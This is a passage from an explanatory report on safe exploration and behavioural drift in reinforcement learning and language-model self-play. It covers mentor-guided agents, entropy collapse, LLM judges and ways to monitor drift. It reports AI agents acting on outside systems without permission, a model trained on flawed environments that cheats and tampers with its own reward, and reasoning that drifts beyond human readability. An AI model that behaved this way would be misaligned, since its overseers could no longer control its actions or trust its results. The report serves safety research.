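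Such an agent would explore very little, so it too has a mentor. It regularly draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, weighted by its beliefs. If the modeled mentor would do better in that world than the agent would do in its own worst case, by more than a random margin, the agent lets the real mentor act. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

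They also proved a guarantee about events that have never happened before. For any event in a chosen class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as high as they like, it never causes the event for the first time. They don't have to describe the event to the agent. But the guarantee no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it. And no one can compute such an agent in general, because it would have to weigh every program that might describe the world.

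Both papers prefer a mentor who acts over a supervisor who only vetoes dangerous actions. A supervisor may not recognise that a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions is dangerous. A mentor would probably never carry out such a sequence, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

### How many questions the agent needs

The guarantees so far establish that questions become rare, but not how many there will be. Plaut and colleagues count them in a setting that doesn't require the agent to weigh every possible world. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding it in every round is the product of these probabilities. The agent never learns the probabilities, only what the mentor does when asked.

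The agent must also be able to use the mentor's answer in similar situations, which the paper calls local generalisation. If the agent takes the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe may differ from that of the right action by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks questions in a share of rounds falling towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the situations into many sections, where the correct action in one gives no information about the correct action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has no information about at least nine tenths of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong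 in about 45% of all rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 0.000025, but the agent's chance of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The problem can be solved if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Under this assumption, the algorithm in the 2025 paper works as follows.

1. An ordinary learning method, which asks the mentor at random from time to time, proposes an action.
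2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took this same action.
3. If that situation is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.

The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the extra risk of each one to L · ε. The agent uses a smaller ε for longer runs, so the total extra risk over the run falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

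The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Over T steps, it grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2) in the 2024 paper and (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) in the 2025 paper. The table shows the share of steps that would involve a question over a million steps, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Features | Steps with a question, 2024 | Steps with a question, 2025 |
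|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With 1,000 features, the 2025 figure is 99%, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for an agent that sees images or long texts. These are upper limits on the number of questions, so a real agent might need far fewer.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, their agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero. They believe this is the first such proof for an unlimited number of possible states.

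However, the agent is compared with its mentor, and self-play is attractive because it can surpass its teachers. A human mentor would probably not have played AlphaGo's move 37. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can reach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one. But that result assumes a limited number of states and possible worlds.

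The number of questions is another obstacle. If AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess had 80 moves each, the 2025 formula would give about 14 million questions even with a single feature, so the mentor would have to be another program. The agent must also notice when a situation is unfamiliar. If it measured similarity the way KataGo's network seems to, it probably would not have asked for help against the cyclic attack.

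### Limiting what an action can reach

Developers can also limit the consequences of the agent's choices without restricting the choices themselves. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to make a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. In the theorem's terms, the agent then cannot reach the worst events.

Language models that run code and use other programs can be kept from forbidden actions by isolating the computers on which they train. In 2026, agents from several companies acted on outside systems without permission during training or testing. OpenAI responded by removing live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. Its statement of 23 October 2026, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes building an "offline world", a stored copy of web material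 in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. OpenAI had paused this training to strengthen the isolation, and resumed it on 1 October.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents keep the browsers and coding tools they need, but can communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI's standard requires the limits to hold even when an agent makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. Isolation relies on software without exploitable flaws, much as a shield relies on a correct model of the environment. OpenAI therefore has its own models search the training systems for weaknesses. They found several, which the company says it used to strengthen its defences. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After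 Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists earlier changes, including separating riskier work from the internet and removing shared services, so that one compromised program doesn't give access to the rest of the network.

Isolation slows research and limits what a model can practise. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. The company accepts that live internet access is useful for teaching web skills, but plans to keep restricting it until its safeguards justify lifting the restriction. Complete physical separation would be even more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said it would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and doubted that the extra security would be worth it. Anthropic has also begun restricting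 internet access for its newest models, according to *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* in The New Indian Express.

Developers have to examine the training environments themselves, meaning the tasks, the tools and the programs that assign rewards, because isolation doesn't stop an agent from learning bad habits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a large review of this kind. By the spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that runs them, wrote a specification that every environment and reward must meet, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training.

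During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks, faulty settings and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Impossible tasks are especially dangerous because an agent that can't succeed as intended has more reason to look for another way. In its guidance for outside testers, Anthropic therefore asks them to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable. It later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks to add real-time monitoring, and some still needed a manual review at the end of August.

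In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model would take harmful actions for a high score and tamper with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This supports reviewing environments, but developers can't infer from it how many flawed ones they can tolerate in a training run, because ordinary runs contain a much smaller share of them.

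The review also missed some flaws, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and the automated checks didn't catch others. Self-play makes such a review harder. Reviewers can test the simulator and the reward before training starts, but the opponents, who are also part of the environment, develop during training. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers had no need to ride boxes until the hiders had learned to lock the ramps.

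## What changes when the players are language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it explores by choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. If it answers the same maths problem eight times, it may try several approaches, and training can reinforce the ones that led to correct answers. Most training of this kind doesn't use tree search, so the model can't learn from an approach it never writes down.

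Most of the evidence on entropy, exploration bonuses, new abilities and language drift comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not from self-play. In RLVR, developers supply a fixed set of problems, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one or runs the model's code against tests. In self-play, the model also sets the problems, judges the answers or plays against a copy of itself. The RLVR findings probably carry over to a self-play program that learns by the same method, but this is an inference.

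### How a group of answers becomes a lesson

GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

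If a problem is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A successful method that the model uses once in 1,000 answers appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight. Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because even a game between two beginners has a winner and a loser.

The main measure of exploration is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer. This measure is rough because differences in wording count as much as differences in method. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough for an enormous number of wordings of the same solution. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where the model checks its own work. Entropy at those points probably matters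 more than the average.

### Entropy collapse

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models (models that had learned only to predict text) on maths and programming problems. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The training used no reward for entropy and no anchor penalty.

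In every run, entropy fell steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

A simple formula fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

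R = b − a · exp(H)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of training data. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, accuracy is 40% at an entropy of 0.7, 49% at 0.1, and reaches its ceiling of 50% at zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for one model family and used it to predict the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms followed the same curve.

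They also explain why entropy falls. For a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every action, one training step changes entropy by about

−η · Cov( log p(a), p(a) · A(a) )

where η is the step size, p(a) is the action's probability and A(a) its advantage. The covariance is positive when the model's likely answers tend to be its better ones. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the common answer is correct and training raises it to 95%, entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If the rare answer is correct and rises to 20%, entropy grows to 0.72. A competent model is usually right when it is confident, so the first case is more common. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and was largest on easy problems, so the problems with the least left to teach do the most to narrow the model.

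Accuracy and entropy both change quickly and then slowly in these runs, so the formula's smooth curve shows a correlation but doesn't prove that falling entropy caused the plateau. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen different patterns with different models or data. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) includes a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet ended with 61% accuracy on a standard maths test with a 3-billion-parameter model and 71% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Methods that preserved more entropy did not reliably do better.

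### Keeping the answers varied

Part of the collapse comes from a safety feature of the training method. GRPO and its predecessor PPO stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability passes a limit, usually 1.2. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this limit hardly affects common tokens. A token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round of training. Even if it reached the limit every round, the rare token would need 22 rounds to get to 50%.

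*DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28, which cuts the 22 rounds to 16. Entropy stayed higher with the new limit. The lower limit stays at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero faster. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the explanation. It proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it even when the rewards are random, so a model can lose variety without learning anything.

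The complete system raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%. The new upper limit added two points, from 36% to 38%, which is less than one extra problem out of 30. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing problems that the model always got right or always got wrong in its sampled answers. The developers added the techniques one at a time, so the gain credited to each may depend on the order. But the figures suggest that choosing problems of the right difficulty can matter more than protecting rare tokens.

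Cui and colleagues found that a simple reward for entropy did not work well, so they limit updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises the model for changing their probabilities. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, the training software, the two methods improved on GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes adjusting the reward for entropy during training to keep entropy above a floor, such as its level before training.

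These methods can still fail badly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown to the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required form. Once nearly every answer in a group was wrong, there was no difference in reward to learn from, so the model never recovered.

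### A bonus for unusual answers

Designers can also reward variety in what an answer contains. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the language model's own internal activity to judge how unusual an answer is. They average this activity over all the tokens of the answer and compress it into a list of 512 numbers, h. The bonus for the answer is

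β · hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼ hⱼᵀ

The sum runs over the model's answers to the same problem, I is the identity matrix, and β and λ are constants. The bonus is small if h points in a direction that many other answers share, and large if it points in a new one. Suppose λ is 1, every h has length 1, and nine of ten answers use the same method while the tenth uses an unrelated one. Each of the nine gets a bonus of 0.1β, and the tenth gets 0.5β.

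The bonus resembles the visit counts used in small problems, but it compares an answer only with others in the same group. Answers from earlier in training don't affect it, so an approach keeps earning the bonus as long as it stays rare. Wrong answers can earn it too, and if β is too large, a model could presumably collect reward for strange answers, much as the agents in Montezuma's Revenge collected it for dangerous behavior.

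Tuyls and colleagues chose this bonus over random network distillation because it needs no additional network. They measured the results by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts as the same model trained with plain GRPO did with 256. Across three maths tests, the bonus reduced the number of attempts needed to match plain GRPO by a factor of 3.2 to 13.4. Results were closer against Unlikeliness, a rival exploration method, with the bonus slightly worse on the AIME up to 64 attempts and better beyond that.

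### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Pass@k is also central to a dispute over what RLVR teaches. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A at least once and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it averages 96%. The trained model averages only 50% because it never solves B.

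Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily. The researchers conclude that such training sharpens existing abilities without adding new ones.

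One objection is that a model may guess the right number after faulty reasoning, which becomes more likely with many attempts. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because the code must pass every test.

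The loss of entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems over many attempts. An anchor penalty towards the base model did not preserve the range of solvable problems either. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same with the penalty as without it, but pass@128 was much lower with it. They tried only one penalty weight, 0.001, so another might work better.

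By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. This supports the view that ordinary RLVR explores too little, because the smaller model could learn the missing methods from examples.

Liu and colleagues argue the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), whose full title claims that prolonged training "expands reasoning boundaries". Sullivan and Koller report in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) that Liu and colleagues found models can develop new behaviour when the reasoning tasks are new to them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims that training on a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Tuyls and colleagues found that, with their bonus, RLVR no longer reduced the number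 of problems a model solved when given many attempts.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts can, in principle, already solve it, but nobody could use that ability. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would produce a proof with enough attempts, so they limited their tests to a practical number of attempts. Their evidence is strong for the training runs they examined, most of which used a fixed set of problems and answers given in a single turn. They leave open whether much longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction would change the result.

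### A setter and a solver

Self-play removes the fixed set of problems. In the version that has attracted the most attention, a setter writes tasks and a solver attempts them, and the same model may play both roles. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, work this way. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the setter for tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the current solver.

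Rewarding the setter for tasks of middling difficulty makes sense because GRPO learns by comparing correct and wrong answers to the same task. If the solver succeeds with probability p, a group of eight answers contains both kinds with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% when p is one half but only 8% when p is 1% or 99%. The setter's reward could, for example, be 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for a task that the solver gets right half the time, 0.36 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero for a task that is always or never solved.

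As the solver masters a kind of task, p rises towards 1 and the setter's reward falls towards zero, so the setter has to write harder or different tasks. Each new task must be within the solver's reach, so the tasks change only a little at a time. But these small changes can add up without limit, and the reward doesn't depend on what the tasks are about. Whether training moves towards useful mathematics or contrived puzzles depends on the model's existing tendencies and the examples it starts from.

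Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured how much starting examples matter in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a review that also reports some experiments. They had language models write 1,000 questions under each of several conditions and estimated the effective number of different kinds of question. Without examples, the two most varied models scored 12.0 and 11.1. The score rose to 29.1 when the setter drew on a whole set of 175 sample instructions, which themselves scored 20.0. Starting examples can therefore widen a setter's range as well as guide it. The experiment covers only the questions a model writes at the outset, so it doesn't show how the range changes over many rounds of self-play.

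The middling-difficulty rule can also reward bad questions. In many subjects the setter can write a problem but can't reliably solve it, so some programs treat the solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose the setter writes a question so vague that the solver's answers split evenly between two readings. The success rate appears to be 50%, so the setter earns the full reward, even though more training can't resolve the ambiguity. This is the same problem as the television showing static. The risk is much lower for tasks that a computer can check by running code.

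Treating the majority answer as correct can also teach the solver to repeat a consistent mistake. In an experiment that Yu and colleagues report, a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on its own labels raised its average score from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds improved the score little or lowered it. A smaller model showed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of further progress to errors accumulating in the labels.

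Self-play may also reinforce unsafe reasoning. During training, an Absolute Zero model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Yu and colleagues cite this as a sign that unsafe patterns can emerge when nobody supervises the intermediate steps, and warn that further self-play could amplify them. A single passage is weak evidence of a lasting goal, since language models can reproduce such text from their training data. But if the final answer was correct, a reward based only on the answer would reinforce the passage along with the rest of the output.

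The review proposes several safeguards:

- Track the entropy of newly generated tasks, and move to less explored ones when it keeps falling.
- Reward the setter for unfamiliar tasks, and keep a store of valuable earlier ones so that the solver doesn't forget them.
- Reward individual reasoning steps as well as the answer, and flag reasoning that reaches a different answer when the question is slightly reworded.
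- Apply a KL penalty only to the steps that look unsafe.
- Record where all outside data came from, and return to an earlier version of the model if some of it turns out to have been tampered with.

These are proposals for future research, and the review doesn't test them together in a working self-play system. Some of them also conflict, because the reward for unfamiliar tasks pushes the model away from its usual behaviour and the KL penalty pulls it back. Limiting the penalty to unsafe steps would reduce the conflict, but only if a program can reliably recognise those steps, including in the unfamiliar tasks the setter has just learned to write.

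### When a language model marks the answers

No program can check whether a story is good, so self-play on open-ended tasks usually uses another language model as the judge. The solver can then earn reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. A judge choosing at random would be right about half the time.

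| Judge | Accuracy without marking criteria | With marking criteria |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 37% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 75% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 84% |

Without criteria, two of these judges preferred the worse answer more often than the better one. A solver trained against either would probably learn to write longer or more elaborately formatted answers. Written criteria helped every judge, but the best one was still wrong in about one case in six. These tests used fixed examples, whereas a solver in training would search for the judge's remaining errors, as the adversaries did against each improved version of KataGo.

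Checkable answers avoid this problem, and *DAPO* uses them for that reason. They don't rule out reward hacking, because a model can still tamper with the tests or find the answer key. Learning such a trick may also affect a model's other behaviour, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with flawed training environments. That experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play adds the risk that a setter earns reward for writing tasks that invite cheating, if the cheating produces the right success rate.

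### Language drift

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing directly requires the reasoning before it to remain readable. Sullivan and Koller call a departure from ordinary human language "language drift" and define it as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(·|x), π(·|x) )

where P gives the probability that people would write a particular piece of reasoning and answer, and π gives the model's probability for the same text. An anchor penalty normally measures the divergence of the agent from the anchor. This definition takes the opposite order, so drift is large when the model almost never writes something that people often write.

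With that choice, drift increases both when a model's language becomes unreadable and when the language only loses variety, so entropy collapse alone can make drift large. Suppose people explain a solution in one of two ways, equally often. A model that writes gibberish half the time and otherwise uses both explanations equally has a drift of 0.69 nats. A model that uses the first explanation 99.9% of the time and the second 0.1% has a drift of 2.8 nats, though everything it writes is readable.

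Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about it.

1. Language drift under RLVR has no upper limit. Two models can give the same final answers with entirely different reasoning, so expected reward can keep rising while the reasoning moves arbitrarily far from human language.
2. Drift under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, has a finite limit. The theorem assumes that the training data give every possible text some probability. If the model's probability for one of these texts approached zero, its training loss would grow without bound, and the theorem considers only training in which the loss never rises.
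3. For any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum expected reward. The highest reward requires complete certainty about the best answer, while people always give some probability to others.

The second theorem limits drift to a finite amount, but that amount can be enormous. A text that makes up a billionth of the data contributes only a billionth of its own penalty to the loss, so the model could make that text extremely unlikely while barely raising the loss.

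Under the third theorem, the amount of reward lost to a limit depends on the task. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats, counting only the answers and not the reasoning. One that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of 0.60, so a limit of 0.6 nats would reduce the reward very little. But if people almost never answer correctly, a model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of about 4.6 nats by the same measure. Sullivan and Koller argue that if such a model reached correct answers through the same reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, the words would no longer have their usual meaning. But a correct new proof in plain English would also count as drift, because people would have been unlikely to write it.

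The paper acknowledges that its theorems don't determine how much drift practical training needs to reach an acceptable reward, and for some tasks it may be very little. RLVR permits unlimited drift but doesn't by itself cause it, and a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than a particular RLVR run. Other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose that drift arises mainly when the task is new to the model and it has to discover behaviour it couldn't already produce.

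To test this, they trained three small base models on school maths problems, each five times with RLVR and five times with fine-tuning. Nobody can compute the probabilities of human language, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. Three small language models were given part of a solution, without the question, and predicted which answer it would reach. In a second test, models from the other training runs of the same kind made the predictions.

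| Model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Legibility to outside readers | Legibility to sister models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The last two columns compare versions with similar accuracy, and a negative number means that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow than the fine-tuned reasoning. The first column counts cases where the model's first or last answer was correct. Before training, the models often answered a question and then invented and answered another, and the scoring program counted only the last answer. About two thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma, which had much more to learn, were the models whose reasoning became harder to read. Even models that started from the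 same parameters and trained on the same problems had trouble following one another's reasoning, so each run seems to have changed the reasoning in a different way.

The results fit the hypothesis, but three models aren't enough to establish it, because Qwen differs from the other two in many ways besides its initial skill. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, higher accuracy on single attempts doesn't prove that Llama and Gemma learned something new, since both could already solve a few of the problems. The fine-tuned models had also learned from solutions people wrote for this dataset, and the readers may have found that style familiar. Sullivan and Koller add that they used small models and only one dataset, and that the drift was milder than in some of the largest models. They have not yet tested the third theorem.

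Evidence from larger models is consistent with the idea that keeping reasoning readable lowers performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which several models became considerably less accurate when the illegible parts of their reasoning were removed, so the models were apparently using text that people couldn't follow.

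None of these experiments used self-play. The closest evidence comes from older work on agents that communicate with each other. Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2020 that word meanings shifted when small language models trained together on games in which one described an object to the other. Like the Hanabi partners with their private hint codes, these agents earned reward whenever they understood each other, whether or not a person could understand them.

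## How can drift into poorly understood behaviour be noticed?

Drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away, during training, from behaviour people have examined. It isn't always bad, since AlphaZero had to move far from random play to become strong. Developers can get some signs of drift with little extra work from numbers that training already produces. Other signs require a second agent, or experts who study the games. The training numbers mostly show that something has changed, and developers need the other signs to find out what.

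### Entropy

Tracking entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the training program already calculates the policy's probabilities. A steep fall can mean that the agent has stopped trying alternatives, but entropy also falls when learning goes well. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, measured the entropy of the network's first move as White in three training runs. Each run began at 4.32 bits, with all 20 moves equally likely, and after a million training steps entropy had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits.

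The entropy of the first move fell during AlphaZero's training but rose over the history of human chess. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, it was 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level games. Both AlphaZero and people were getting better at chess, so developers can learn little from a trend in entropy unless they can compare it with earlier runs they understand.

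Entropy also misses a switch from one habit to another. McGrath and colleagues looked at the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening in which Black's main choices on the third move are a quiet pawn move (a6) and a knight move (Nf6) known as the Berlin defence. Four runs of the same program, differing only in their random starting point, ended with these preferences:

| Training run | Pawn move | Knight move |
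|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

The policies are about equally concentrated in all four runs, so entropy would hardly distinguish them.

### Distance from a known policy

KL divergence does distinguish them, but it requires running a second network on the same positions. In this position, run 1 diverges from run 2 by at least 3.2 nats, more than the 2.3 nats a 10% quantilizer can ever move from its anchor. Yet McGrath and colleagues note that there is no major difference between the two replies in chess theory, so an alarm set at 3 nats would give a false alarm here.

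A small KL divergence can accompany a serious change in behaviour. If an agent deletes a user's files once in a million decisions, and training raises this to once in a thousand, the new policy's divergence from the old one is only about 0.006 nats. KL divergence weights each change by how often the action occurs and ignores its consequences, so someone still has to judge whether the change is bad.

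The result also depends on the policy chosen for comparison. Suppose an agent chooses action A 90% of the time, and each new checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) lowers this by one percentage point until it reaches 10%. Each checkpoint diverges from the previous one by at most 0.0006 nats, and the 80 divergences add up to about 0.02. But the last checkpoint diverges from the first by 1.76 nats. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints therefore detects sudden changes but misses slow ones. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed policy detects both, but the divergence from that policy will grow in almost any run in which the agent learns something.

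Developers must also decide which positions to average over. If they use records of human games, the average leaves out everything the agent does in positions people never reach.

### Unfamiliar positions and conflicting estimates

A novelty measure covers those positions because it tracks which states the agent reaches rather than which actions it chooses there. Developers could train a random network distillation predictor on games that people have reviewed, freeze it, and flag any state where its error is large. If the predictor kept learning, its error on the new behaviour would soon fall and the behaviour would no longer be flagged. Such a measure might have caught the simulated insulin program, whose doses all looked normal.

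A test for novelty would also flag much ordinary progress. In hide-and-seek, the first climb up a ramp and the first ride on a box would both have been new, but only the ride exploited a flaw in the simulator. The test can miss danger in a familiar setting too. For example, the gift attack on KataGo uses a common shape on the board, which would probably not look novel.

Another approach is to train several value networks and look for positions where they disagree. If two of them rate the same position at 0.8 and −0.6, at least one must be wrong by 0.7 or more. Unlike a distance, disagreement is evidence of an error, though it doesn't identify which network is wrong. Each added network takes more compute.

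Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used a related test to find positions worth studying. They compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo apart and kept the positions in which the two chose different moves. The test picks out what the program learned late in training.

Agreement among networks is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained in similar ways can share a mistake. Several other Go programs shared KataGo's blind spot for cyclic attacks, so a panel of such networks might have agreed on the wrong evaluation.

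### New opponents and human readers

A newly trained opponent can expose a mistake that all the estimates share. This takes far more compute, because the opponent needs a long training run. But a win is direct evidence that something is wrong, and people can study the games to find out what. An opponent that fails to win shows only that this search found nothing. Training an opponent is also no help in detecting odd behaviour that doesn't make the agent lose, such as exploiting a simulator flaw that benefits both sides.

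People can look for anything they are able to recognise. McGrath and colleagues generated games between AlphaZero checkpoints, playing the one at 16,000 training steps against the one at 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, read a random sample of 100 games from each pairing before he saw any of the team's measurements.

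Kramnik could easily describe how AlphaZero's play had changed during training. At 16,000 steps, it valued the pieces only crudely and lost material in exchanges against the 32,000-step version. By 64,000 steps, it assessed danger to the king much better. At 128,000, it could predict which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended and won with the extra material. Measurements of the network were consistent with his description. Material began to matter in its evaluations at about 16,000 steps, and king safety and mobility began to matter at 32,000 and later.

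Reading a sample of games works for finding common habits. If a behaviour occurs in one game in a thousand, a sample of 100 games has about a 90% chance of not including it. Developers can choose which games to read by using signals that are quicker to check, but then they see only the kinds of drift that those signals detect.

### Searching the network for human concepts

Two agents can play the same move for different reasons, so researchers have also examined what goes on inside the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the published version of the preprint, describe a method called probing. A concept here is anything a program can calculate from a chess position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or the score that the chess engine Stockfish gives for king safety. For each concept, they did the following:

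1. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the concept's value in each.
2. They ran the positions through a saved AlphaZero network and recorded the activations, the 16,384 numbers that one of its layers produces.
3. They fitted a formula that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of these numbers, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero.
4. They tested the formula on 30,000 other positions, and repeated the process for every layer and many checkpoints.

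On the scale they used, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. They kept the formula simple because a powerful one might compute the concept even if the network had never learned it. As a further check, they fitted the same kind of formula to the raw board and to an untrained network.

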